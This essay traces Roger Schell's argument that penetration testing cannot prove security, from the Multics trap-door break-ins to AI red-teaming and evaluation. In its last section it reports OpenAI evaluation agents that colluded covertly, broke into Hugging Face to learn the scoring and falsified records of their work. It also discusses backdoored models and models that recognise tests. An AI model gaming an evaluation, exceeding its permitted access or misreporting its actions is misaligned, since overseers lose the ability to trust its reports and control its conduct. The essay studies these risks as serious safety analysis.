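# Roger Schell's argument against penetrate-and-patch security testing, and its application to AI

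## Who is Roger Schell, and what did his break-in teams find?

Roger Schell is an American computer scientist and retired US Air Force colonel. In the early 1970s he introduced the idea of the security kernel, a small core of a computer system that controls all access to the system's information. He has argued ever since against what he calls penetrate and patch, the practice of attacking a system to find security holes, fixing the ones found, and treating the result as secure. He thinks such a system may still be highly vulnerable, and that confidence in its security has to come from its design.

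Schell was writing about military computers, but writers on AI safety have compared penetrate and patch with red-teaming and evaluations, two ways of testing AI models. Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system behave in unwanted ways in order to find its faults. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. How good the comparison is depends partly on what Schell's teams found and what sort of machine they found it in.

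Schell came to security through air defence. In the 1960s he managed software for SAGE, the computer network that controlled American interceptors and some nuclear-tipped missiles. In the oral history *An Interview with Roger R. Schell, Ph.D* (Yost, 2012), he recalls refusing to sign a report on the safety of those missiles. The report relied on keys and switches in human hands, but the keys only sent input to a computer, which gave the launch command. Nobody knew how to inspect a program and be sure that it did its job and nothing else. He worried most about subversion, which means deliberately planting a hidden weakness in a system while people are building, distributing or maintaining it.

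The Air Force sent Schell to MIT in 1968. Several professors there told him to avoid security as a thesis topic if he wanted to finish, because the problem had no solution. He took their advice and finished in 1971. When he returned to the Air Force, it assigned him to work on security.

His later career followed from that assignment. From 1981 to 1984 he was deputy director of what became the National Security Agency's National Computer Security Center. The centre produced the Orange Book (1983), the US government's criteria for grading the security of computer products, and Schell had the final say on its technical content. Higher grades required more assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system has the properties its makers claim. After retiring from the Air Force, he worked on GEMSOS, a commercial security kernel, at Gemini Computers, a company he had helped to found.

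### One computer, several levels of secrecy

In 1971, Schell faced a problem from the Pentagon. An Air Force computer centre there served the Air Staff, which worked with Secret information, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which worked with Top Secret information. The two wanted to share files on one machine without letting Secret users read the Top Secret files.

Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, an article for Air Force officers, explains the difficulty by distinguishing two ways of running a computer. In "dedicated mode", everyone who can reach the machine has clearance for everything in it. Guards, fences and secure communication lines protect the information, so the computer doesn't have to. Schell argues that even a faulty or subverted machine leaks nothing in this mode, because everyone inside the perimeter has the right to see its contents. In "multilevel mode", the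 machine holds information that some of its users may not see, and its own hardware and programs have to keep it from them. An attacker then needs only ordinary user access and a way to defeat those internal controls. The same model of computer can therefore be safe in dedicated mode and unsafe in multilevel mode.

Dedicated mode was safe but expensive. The Air Force could buy a separate computer for each level of secrecy, or run the levels at different hours and wipe the memory in between. It could also clear every user for everything and have someone check all the output by hand. None of these options suited a commander who needed to combine intelligence and battlefield data quickly. Schell had run into this problem himself during the Vietnam War, when warnings about enemy missile sites often reached the people directing American aircraft too late because staff transferred the information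 by hand.

### From the Ware Report to the end of the kernel programme

The first official study of the problem was the Ware Report of 1970, written by a Defense Science Board task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Schell told Yost he was dissatisfied with the report because it described how hard the problem was but not what to do about it. So he commissioned a second panel to start from the Ware Report and find solutions. Its secretary was James Anderson, a consultant who had sat on Ware's task force and was teaching Schell how to break into computers.

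The panel's ten members met six times in 1972. Their report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), treats the malicious user as the central threat. This user is authorized to run programs on the machine and uses that access to take over the operating system. Manufacturers had not planned for such a user. They had built controls to contain accidents, and the panel thought it hopeless to add real security afterwards. The panel also criticized the Ware Report, which it said might have done harm by listing criteria that were necessary but not sufficient for security.

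The panel recommended starting instead from a precise model of what "secure" means and building towards it. Its central idea was the reference monitor, an abstract mechanism that checks every access to information, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough to verify. A security kernel is the hardware and small body of software that implement a reference monitor. If the kernel is correct, the rest of the software can contain mistakes, or even hostile code, without leaking secrets. The panel hoped to apply formal verification to the kernel, that is, mathematical proof that a design or program meets a precise specification.

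This was Schell's idea. By his account, some people at a workshop in Princeton thought it was a pipe dream, and others saw only an ordinary operating system under a new name. The panel eventually signed a report recommending it. Schell told Yost that most members were not convinced, but that they needed something to put in the report and nobody had a better proposal.

The programme that followed was small, and Schell funded it with money from wherever he could find it. Pentagon officials complained that its budget doubled every year even though they kept cutting it to zero, which he says was roughly true. Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to the programme in August 1976, and the work had wound down by September 1977. By Schell's figures, the Air Force had completed $8 million of work, and a full prototype needed about $10 million more over four years. He traces the decision to the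 Pentagon's research directorate, whose last objection was that a secure multilevel system would not be useful even if it worked. The Air Force added that it should not have to pay alone for a problem the other services shared.

Schell wrote the 1979 article after this defeat, first as a paper at the Air War College. Officials tried to stop its publication, at one point declaring it classified, and it appeared only after some cuts. It ends with a call to resume work on the kernel.

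### The break-ins

Much of the article's force comes from a series of attacks by tiger teams, authorised groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The teams attacked computers proposed as secure enough for sensitive data. Each team started as a legitimate user with access to a small part of the information and tried to reach the rest. Schell writes that the teams found serious weaknesses every time, within a few hours or days.

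Some of the holes were embarrassingly simple. An IBM 370 held closely guarded information about which contractors the Air Force might choose, and relied on passwords to protect it. The team printed the password file simply by requesting it by name, and left no record of the theft. The designers had not considered how the ordinary ability to print a file affected security.

Three of the cases concern GCOS, a General Electric operating system that later passed to Honeywell, and they are the closest the article comes to a test of patching. The first was at the Pentagon. To check a password, GCOS copied part of the password list into main memory and left it there, where a user could print it. Defenders of the idea replied that government designers, who took security more seriously, would avoid such mistakes. An organisation handling intelligence data then put a good deal of effort into fixing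 basically the same system, and was confident of the result. The team got round the fixes easily. It could read everything on the machine, and from there could reach classified information on other computers in the same network.

The third GCOS machine was for a major command and control system. Its advocates told the users not to worry because the contract required multilevel security. After an extensive evaluation, the evaluators concluded that the flaws were too deep and complex for practical repair, and that the computer was "not only insecure but insecurable". Anderson's panel had similarly reported in 1972 that the operating system of Honeywell's 6000 series had major flaws that any user able to program could exploit.

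Multics is the more telling target because its designers had tried hard to make it secure. Van Vleck, one of its developers, writes in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that they wanted access controls nobody could bypass, at a time when any user who could run a program could take over any existing machine. Schell agreed that Multics had the best security design of any system he had seen. Honeywell was advertising it in the *Wall Street Journal* as safe for a company's most sensitive data.

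The team still got in. In one case, Multics checked that a user's request was allowed before carrying it out, but the user could change the request between the two steps because a programmer had taken a shortcut to save time. Schell and Paul Karger, an Air Force officer on his staff, described the work in *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* (1974).

The team perfected the attack on an Air Force machine, then used it on the MIT machine and took the password file. Multics stored passwords in scrambled form, but the scrambling was weak. Van Vleck, who wrote it, says the attackers needed to try at most a few hundred possibilities for each password. They handed him his own password on a slip of paper. Schell remembers a demonstration for a Honeywell vice-president in which a system administrator changed his password and Karger promptly printed out the new one. Critics told Schell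 that this was theatre, not science. He more or less concedes the point to Yost, but the demonstration persuaded Honeywell to share the cost of improving the system.

The team also planted a trap door in Multics. A trap door is a set of hidden instructions that bypass the security checks when someone gives a secret trigger, in this case a password. This one was fewer than 10 instructions out of 100,000, and it would have kept working after Honeywell repaired the flaw that let the team in. According to Schell, Honeywell could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked. The team had put it in the master copy of the operating system, so Honeywell distributed it to every Multics installation. Multics kept a log of who had opened what, which recorded the intrusion, but the team edited the log.

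Honeywell then brought out a new Multics computer that corrected every flaw the team had reported. The team went to the company's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, and broke into the new computer too, using a hole that the repairs had created.

Van Vleck's account is a useful check on the Multics story because he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of his own system. He confirms the break-in and the stolen passwords, and says the team permanently installed a tool that let it read any file and alter any location in memory. He does not mention Honeywell's failed search for the trap door or the second break-in at Phoenix. He does say the attack led to better hardware, which automatically checked for the kind of error the team had exploited, so a penetration test did produce a real improvement. He adds that nobody ever discovered a back door in the newer machines, but if Schell's account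 of the failed search is right, that is weak evidence that there was none.

Schell's last case involved a different computer. The Air Staff had praised a set of programs on it for keeping classified and unclassified work apart. Starting from an unclassified job, the team took over the operating system and rewrote those programs to secretly keep a copy of each classified job. A later unclassified job collected the copies.

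Schell took part in all of these break-ins and reports them himself. He says he included only attacks he had joined so that his account would be accurate, which is reasonable, but it means the examples are one man's experience and not a survey. He also had a stake in the outcome, because every successful break-in strengthened the argument for the kernel. The article doesn't give team sizes or the number of attempts, and Schell warns against using the examples to judge which flaws are most common or which manufacturers are worst.

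Other sources support Schell's account less than they appear to. Anderson's panel observed in 1972 that no known tiger team had yet failed, which would extend the record beyond Schell's own cases. But Anderson had been involved in most of the early break-ins that Schell describes, and Schell was the panel's programme manager. Schell also heard an older story from Anderson, about an attempt in the late 1960s to run classified and unclassified work on one machine at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. The testers kept fixing the "last bug" and then finding another, until they planted a trap door to show the sponsors that the exercise was pointless. Schell was not there, and calls the story a legend when he tells it to Yost.

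The article mentions one system that a tiger team failed to penetrate, a laboratory prototype of the security kernel that was about 1,000 instructions long. Schell's own programme had sponsored the prototype.

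## Why did Schell hold that testing and patching cannot show a system is secure?

By Schell's own reasoning, the tiger team's failure to break into the prototype kernel proved very little. An attack can fail because the system is sound or because the attackers missed something, and the testers usually can't tell which. Schell mentions the failure only in passing and rests the case for the kernel on other grounds. In *Thirty Years Later*, a 2002 paper that reprints the 1974 report on Multics, Karger and Schell stand by the report's statement that a tiger team "can only show the existence of vulnerabilities but cannot prove their non-existence".

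### The argument of 1979

Schell gives a fuller version of the argument in the 1979 article, under the heading "Futility of evaluation by penetration". He distinguishes two ways of evaluating a computer's internal controls. If the designers worked from a sound and precise theory, an evaluator can analyse the controls directly. Otherwise, an advocate of the system can look for a way in, fail to find one, and argue that none exists because he doesn't know of any. If he does find a hole, he can patch it and then make the same argument.

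Schell used the example of the Enigma cipher machine, which German commanders in the Second World War considered completely safe. The Allies' knowledge of U-boat positions must have puzzled them, but they never accepted that the British were reading their messages. Schell concluded that a system cannot be assumed secure just because no one has demonstrated a compromise. He thought Air Force officials were making the same mistake as the Germans when they asked for examples of enemy agents caught in the act, since a competent computer intruder would leave no such evidence.

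In principle, an evaluator could determine whether a system is secure by running every possible program on it and checking whether any got past the controls. Schell writes that for any substantial computer, the sun would burn out before this was finished. A real test therefore covers only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and he thought that finding and patching holes this way gave a "poor marginal return" in security.

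Schell drew his reasons mostly from the break-ins. New attackers tended to find new holes, even after earlier teams had found all they could, and a real enemy would probably bring new people. The holes came from oversights in a difficult design problem, rarely from stupidity, so the people writing the fixes faced the same difficulty and were likely to make new mistakes. Breaking in didn't require rare skill. Most computer professionals didn't know how to break into the systems they used, because they wanted to get a job done, but even junior and inexperienced ones consistently succeeded when assigned to try. Attackers also didn't have to be authorised users, because strangers could get in through telephone connections, tapped lines and links to other computers.

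Attackers could also practise on a similar computer first, as the team had with Multics. In 2002 Karger and Schell concluded that software that watches for intrusions would therefore have had only a single anomaly to detect, and would have had to react before the intruders erased the evidence.

Schell's last reason is that most tiger teams could easily miss a dormant trap door, because they looked for accidental flaws that anyone might find. He expected a hostile professional to prefer trap doors. Schell suggests that anything the computer receives from outside could trigger one, even an unclassified telegram.

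He calls the whole exercise a game of wits in which the designer must find every hole and the enemy needs only one.

Schell also thought the Air Force was lucky, in a way, that its computers were so insecure. As long as tiger teams kept getting in, nobody could seriously claim that the tests had shown a system to be secure. He expected the greater danger to come later, when teams began failing to break in and the claim became plausible. Patching makes this happen sooner, because it removes the holes that testers know how to find, whether or not many others remain.

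### How much a clean test is worth

Schell gives no figures beyond the remark about the sun, but the time a search would take is easy to calculate. Suppose a trap door opens when it receives a secret number 100 bits long. There are 2<sup>100</sup> such numbers, or about 1.27 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A tester trying a billion of them every second would need about 1.27 × 10<sup>21</sup> seconds to try them all, which is about 40 trillion years, or nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the time, and the person planting the trap door chooses how many bits to use.

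Anderson, Irvine and Schell point out in *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare* (2004) that even this calculation understates the tester's difficulty, because it assumes that the tester knows where to enter the guesses and would recognise success. (This is Emory Anderson, not the James Anderson of the 1972 panel.) Someone checking an ordinary system doesn't know whether it contains a trap door, what kind of input would open it, or what it would do, and might set it off without noticing. Planting a trap door is much easier than finding one. As a student project, Emory Anderson put one into the Linux operating system with eleven lines of code scattered over several places. A single corrupted network packet switched it on or off.

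The same paper uses an example from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to show what would make testing conclusive. A device that adds two 72-bit numbers has 2<sup>144</sup> possible pairs of inputs, too many to check. But an engineer who knows that the device is a chain of 72 one-bit adders can test each adder completely, check that they are properly connected, and conclude that the whole device works. The tests are conclusive only because the engineer knows how the device is built, which is why Schell wanted confidence to come from design.

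For accidental flaws, random testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 independent tests with randomly chosen inputs and sees no failures. If the system failed once in every 1,000 tries on average, the chance of this result would be 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the tester can rule out failure rates above roughly 0.1%, but not lower ones. Yet a system with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 95% chance of failing at least once if someone else makes 3,000 independent attempts. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

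This still assumes that the attacker picks inputs at random, but attackers read the documentation and the code, learn from near misses, and concentrate on the places where a designer is likely to have made a mistake. For example, ordinary use would hardly ever trigger the Multics flaw that let a user change a request after the system had approved it, but a user who knew about the flaw could trigger it on purpose. A trap door is the extreme case, because a random tester would set it off about once in 10<sup>30</sup> tries, while someone who knows the trigger would succeed every time.

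Tiger teams choose their inputs too, so they find far more flaws than random testing would, but the statistics of random testing don't apply to their results. If a tiger team finds no flaws, nobody can attach a confidence level to that result without knowing how the team's choices compare with the next team's.

### The 2001 essay

In *Information Security: Science, Pseudoscience, and Flying Pigs* (2001), Schell argued that the science of security was strong but suffered "unconscionable neglect". Researchers had learned how to build systems with "verifiable protection" and how to use them to meet pressing security needs. Meanwhile, society was coming to depend on the internet, and planned, coordinated attacks were a growing threat. In his view, the profession lacked the discipline and will to use the science, and instead pursued "pseudoscience and flying pigs".

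In a passage from the essay that he quotes in Muehlhauser's interview *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), Schell writes that the failure of penetrate and patch on military systems in the late 1960s helped prompt the Ware Report. On this account, the field had learned the lesson by 1970 and later forgot it.

A year after the essay, Karger and Schell complained that quality-assurance tests and friendly hackers were among the most common grounds for calling a system secure. They cited a proposal to have students try to hack voting machines. They wrote that such methods were "utterly useless" against a trap door with a secret key. In a footnote, they granted that penetration testing finds some flaws worth repairing, and one of them worked in an IBM laboratory that did such testing professionally.

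Schell told Muehlhauser that the neglect is partly about money. He said that executives gain little from investments that take decades to pay off, security companies earn much of their revenue from flawed products, and intelligence agencies benefit from holes they can exploit. Schell had a stake in this, since he spent much of his career selling high-assurance systems. He and Karger also report the less sinister explanation that vendors believed customers wouldn't pay for high assurance, though customers replied that no mainstream vendor had ever offered it to them.

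### Do the flaws run out?

Schell's argument contains two separate claims. The first is that tests cannot prove that a system too large to test completely has no flaws. This is a matter of logic, and it would be true even if patching worked very well. The second is that patching adds little security. This is an empirical claim that depends on how many flaws a system has, how quickly people find them and how many new ones they add, so it could be true of GCOS in 1975 and false of some other program today.

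The field long accepted Schell's objections to both testing and patching. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, write that early analysts found the work of finding and fixing flaws "unending" in most cases. Some fixes created new flaws, and some flaws could not be fixed because the system depended on them. One of the two sources they cite for the endless supply of flaws is Schell's 1979 article, so this is only partly independent support. Landwehr and colleagues also warn that better design doesn't remove the need for testing, because programmers can reintroduce a flaw that the designers had avoided.

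The best case against the empirical claim comes from Mozilla, whose engineers began using AI models in early 2026 to search its Firefox browser for flaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws, from 112 reports submitted over two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). An early version of the next model they tried, Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 more. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

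Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. Mozilla accepts Schell's point that an attacker needs only one hole. It argues that attackers had the advantage because they could spend months of expert labour finding a flaw that automated tools had missed. If a machine can cheaply find everything an expert can, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla reports that Mythos Preview could find every category of flaw that people find, and that it found nothing an elite researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla doesn't expect further flaws beyond human comprehension, because people designed Firefox in parts they can understand.

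A toy calculation shows why it matters to find nearly all the holes. Suppose a program has 300 holes and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one independently. The attacker gets in 95% of the time. If the maker patches half the holes, that chance only falls to 78%, which fits Schell's complaint about poor returns. It falls to 26% with 30 holes left and 3% with three left. But a stronger attacker, with a 10% chance of finding each hole, still gets in 96% of the time when 30 remain. So patching in bulk could help a great deal where patching a few holes at a time did not, provided that attackers don't improve as fast as defenders.

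Schell's premises support a fairly strong reply. The jump from 22 flaws to 271 looks like an example of his observation that new attackers find new holes, with a new model in place of a new team. The comparison isn't clean, because the first search may have been less thorough. A person could have found every flaw that Mythos Preview found, but that is no evidence about the flaws it missed.

Figures since then don't show that flaws are running out. Firefox 160, released in November, fixed almost 100 flaws, about half of them high severity, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws that month and more than 1,400 the month before, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier, and credits AI for much of the increase. Curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, has some of the most heavily audited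 code in the world. Its lead developer, Stenberg, says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that the rate of reports "does not slow down" and that their quality is now high, though many are duplicates or ordinary bugs. Cloudflare's chief executive expects AI to keep uncovering critical flaws for years, according to TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026).

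None of this refutes Mozilla either. When a much better search tool arrives, the counts will rise sharply at first whether a huge number of flaws remain or almost none. The totals also mix old flaws with ones in newly written code. It would take several years of falling counts, while search tools kept improving, to show that the old flaws were running out.

There are reasons to doubt that security flaws will run out completely. Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* that a program can contain a flaw that no one can recognise without knowing what the software is for and who should be allowed to do what. Modern programs also depend on other organisations' code, which the people searching for flaws may never see. A program can also become unsafe because its surroundings change, even if nobody alters the program itself. For this reason, Rick Smith,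 who worked on highly evaluated military systems, argues in Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013) that all serious software needs patching. He was answering Schell, who had said that a high-assurance system should never need a security patch.

Flaws must also be patched once they are found, and patching can fall behind. At a meeting in May 2026, a Microsoft manager said that Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them, according to a ProPublica investigation republished on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page. In April alone, it had found 90 critical bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. Josh Aas writes in the Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that attackers may soon have similar tools, and that nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

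So far, known attacks haven't risen with the number of known flaws. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a small IT firm's own count, puts Microsoft's flaws for the year at 4.7 times the 2025 total, while the number marked as exploited fell from 23 to 21. This might mean that patching is keeping attackers out, or that attackers never needed more than a couple of dozen flaws. The count also covers only the attacks that somebody noticed, and a successful attack can go unnoticed, as when the Germans didn't realize that Enigma had been broken.

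For planted flaws, AI may weaken Schell's case more than he allowed for. The 40-trillion-year calculation applies to guessing the trigger, but a model that reads the code might notice a few instructions that don't belong there. People have found trap doors without the trigger before. Karger and Schell report that a security audit at General Motors uncovered one they had planted in Multics, because it returned an odd error. This conflicts with Van Vleck's statement that nobody ever found one in the newer machines. But Anderson and colleagues write that a careful attacker can keep a trap door out of the readable source code by altering the finished program or the compiler, which translates source code into a running program. Mozilla's results don't show how well a model would find a trap door hidden this way.

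If Mozilla is right, some future model will search Firefox and find no vulnerabilities. Patching might by then have made Firefox very hard to attack. But Schell warned about this situation in 1979, and Mozilla would need some reason besides that result to believe that the next model would find nothing too.

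## Do red-teaming and evaluation of AI models have the same limits?

The one direct link between Schell's work and AI safety is his 2014 interview with Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Neither man mentioned AI, but Muehlhauser asked whether anyone had started research on a security or safety problem a decade or two before it became urgent, a relevant question for an institute concerned with machines that didn't exist yet. Schell offered the kernel programme as an example but didn't expect there to be many others. He said that even in the cases he knew of, people had made little use of the results when the problem arrived.

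Few if any other writers on AI safety seem to cite Schell, but several have reached similar conclusions on their own, usually from experience in security or safety engineering.

*Security Mindset* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who had worked in computer security since 2000, both attacking and defending, describes a client that commissioned a penetration test every year. Each time, the author reported the same flaw, which let an attacker insert code into a web page. The client kept writing more elaborate filters to block whichever attack was in the latest report. A proper fix would have changed how the site displayed users' text, so that a browser never treated it as code. The author warns against the same habit in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

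But the post gives patching more credit than Schell did. The software industry went through many failed fixes for this flaw before people understood the right one. So the post recommends keeping lists of known failures, even though an intelligent attacker will find something that isn't on the list. The worry about advanced AI is that the first real failure could be fatal, leaving no series of failures to learn from.

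A report from the hacker conference DEF CON concluded that red-teaming alone cannot protect AI systems, according to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* (2025). One of its complaints was that the documentation of what models are supposed to do is fragmented. James Anderson's panel wanted to start from a precise model of "secure" for a similar reason, because testers need a standard to test a system against. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that testers concentrate on flaws in the model and overlook how models, users and their surroundings interact. People who want mathematical proofs of AI safety object that red-teaming can find problems but cannot show that none remain.

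### How far a clean record goes

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) quantify the limits of testing in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Their argument comes from safety engineering, where the main concern is accidents, so it holds even if nobody is attacking the system. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, they put the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing at about 50%. Commercial aircraft have to limit catastrophic failures to about one in a billion hours. Establishing that by testing alone would take about 115,000 years of operation.

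One way to get the 50% figure is to treat every failure rate as equally likely before the test. The chance of *m* more hours without a failure is then *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is one half when *m* equals *n*. The same formula works for conversations with a chatbot. Suppose a developer tests a model in 10,000 conversations typical of real use and sees no serious failure. If the public then has 10 million conversations with it, the chance of no serious failure is about 0.1%.

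Failure-free testing justifies more confidence when engineers understand how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers have examined a design and are 95% confident that it has no faults, *n* hours without failure can support confidence in another 10*n* hours. They think nobody can currently gain that confidence in a machine-learning system, because its behaviour comes from training on examples and its inner workings are opaque. A developer can therefore conclude less from a clean test of an AI model than an engineer could from the same test of a well-understood aircraft system.

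### Schell's reasons, applied to a trained model

Schell's point about the number of possible inputs applies easily to language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible 100-token messages. That number proves little by itself, since most of the messages are gibberish and a model may treat similar messages alike. If testers could count on the model to do so, they could learn a lot about the untested messages from a modest sample.

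*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model that answers a question correctly once will do so again, or will answer a close variant correctly. The paper tests 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Across all 18 models, this strict score was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points lower than a lenient score that required only one success per family.

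For the best models, the drop is about as large as occasional slips would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time would get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time if its errors were independent. Nobody was attacking the models, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, so the benchmark provides little direct evidence about safety. It does show that a model can pass a test and then fail the same question or a barely different one. An ordinary program usually does the same thing every time it gets the same input, so a tester in the 1970s could at least rely on the result for an input he had tried.

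Schell's observation that new attackers find new holes applies well to AI models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against attackers who adapted to them. All 12 failed, although most had stopped nearly every attack in their original tests.

The comparison is less clear for fixes. When Honeywell repaired Multics, its programmers could read the code and work out which requests the repair covered. An AI developer often fixes unwanted behaviour by training the model on more examples. This may suppress only cases that resemble the examples, and may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. It may also improve the model's response to situations nobody thought to list, which a patch to a password program doesn't do. The developer has to run more tests to see which of these happened, and those tests have the same limits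 as the earlier ones. This is one argument for having software outside the model enforce security limits even after an attacker has manipulated the model, as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes.

Trap doors may be a worse problem in AI than in the systems Schell attacked. Someone who controls part of a model's training could make it misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase, and a tester would have no better chance of guessing the phrase than of guessing a trap door's password. A person reading source code might notice a few lines that don't belong, but nobody can work out a large model's behaviour by reading its billions of numbers in the same way.

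Researchers have partial substitutes for reading the code. In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman describes a trial in which auditors used several independent methods, including some that examine a model's internal workings. The auditors learned important things about the model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests did not readily show. Bowman notes that the trial's conditions were fairly favourable.

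### When the model can recognise the test

GCOS could not distinguish a tiger team from an ordinary user. An AI model may be able to detect from the details of a task that it is being tested, and behave differently in real use. This resembles a trap door that nobody has to plant, and any sign that the test is over could trigger it. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would pass them all for the same reason. The formula *n*/(*n* + *m*) would no longer apply either, since it assumes that the system behaves the same way during and after the test.

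In July 2026, AI agents went further and interfered with the test itself, a cybersecurity evaluation run by the AI company OpenAI. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board. Several hundred of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. METR also found 96 agents with falsified records of what they had done. The systems under test had altered the testers' records, whereas in the Multics break-in the testers edited the log of the system they were attacking.

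The incident isn't an example of a model behaving perfectly until the test was over, as the agents took few steps to hide their actions from people. Even so, OpenAI had earlier shut down one of the agents' channels without realising what it was.

### The case for testing and fixing

Hardly anyone in this debate wants less testing. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls red-teaming and other evaluations fundamental to understanding what AI systems can do. People disagree about whether repeated testing and fixing can make a model safe enough to use, and their answers depend largely on whether they expect another chance after a failure.

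Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that computer security is the wrong comparison for the part of AI safety that aims to give models good values. He was answering Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who wants AI researchers to think more like security experts. In security, Pope writes, a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. He argues that the training process doesn't adapt to defeat the developers' methods, so he thinks a training method that gives a model acceptable values 99% of the time would be very close to a full solution.

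Pope accepts that users will attack a model after its release, but argues that ChatGPT doesn't itself steer ordinary conversations towards its weak spots. He also argues that good values don't require perfect resistance to attack. Extreme pain or starvation could make any person behave badly, yet nobody concludes that all people have bad values. In his view, what matters is whether a person or an AI tries to avoid such situations.

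Schell's argument may not apply to every part of AI safety. He assumed an enemy looking for the one remaining hole, and a well-meaning model handling ordinary requests may not face one. But whether a 99% chance of training a good model is enough depends on what happens the other 1% of the time. If developers notice the bad model and retrain it, they lose some time and money. If a single bad model could do irreversible harm, 99% isn't nearly enough. If each model independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad model reaches 50% after 69 models.

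Pope grants that a sufficiently bad failure would create an adversary, but he doesn't think this makes current research on values adversarial. His critics answer that training rewards whatever scores well, which can include gaming the score. Training could therefore produce a model that works against its testers without any hostile intent behind the process. The OpenAI incident is some evidence for their side, since the agents put great effort into defeating the scoring.

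Bowman concedes more to Schell. His plan is named after the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Under the plan, developers train a model and audit it with perhaps half a dozen largely independent methods. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. Bowman recommends this because he doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough before companies start relying on AI systems that do research at a roughly human level.

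Bowman admits that the plan largely does without principled, highly confident arguments for safety. He wants red teams to build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past the safeguards. If the red teams fail, he would count that as "only indirect and contingent positive evidence for safety", because there are many other ways for a model to be misaligned. Schell's argument about tiger teams is similar, since a team that fails to break into a system may have missed other flaws.

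Bowman also worries that repeated testing makes the tests less reliable, since each round of retraining favours models that happen to get past them. He thinks a full set of excellent safeguards might survive thousands of rounds, while a set of two or three could fail after a handful. A toy calculation shows that repeated testing is a problem even if the tests stay just as reliable. Suppose that a sound model always passes and a dangerous one passes 1% of the time. If half of all training attempts produce a sound model, about 1% of the models that pass will be dangerous. If only one attempt in a hundred produces a sound model, about half of the models that pass will be dangerous. So developers should trust a clean result much less if it comes after dozens of failures than if it comes on the first try.

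The plan assumes that some known method would expose a dangerous model before it did irreversible harm. Bowman's evidence is that researchers had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. This is encouraging, but researchers wouldn't have seen misalignment that no test could catch. Schell made the same point about officials who asked for examples of competent computer spies. Bowman expects the plan's assumption to start failing once models reason much better than people do.

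Some engineers who verify computer chips would make the loop of testing and fixing more systematic. They would list the ways situations can vary, such as what someone asks a model to do, who is asking and how the model should respond. They would then record which combinations they have tested and treat the rest as a known risk. After a failure, they would fix the problem they found and add tests for the whole class of similar situations. This would improve on penetrate and patch by showing developers where the gaps in their testing are. But it wouldn't reveal kinds of variation that nobody had thought of, and Schell's teams often got in through something the designers had overlooked.

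Supporters of this method say it suits a model that is already mostly aligned. They regard defending against a badly misaligned model as an extremely hard problem, closer to security. They also assume that developers can return to an earlier, sound version of the model, which requires knowing when the trouble started. In one case, OpenAI's agents had been communicating for weeks before the company understood what was happening.

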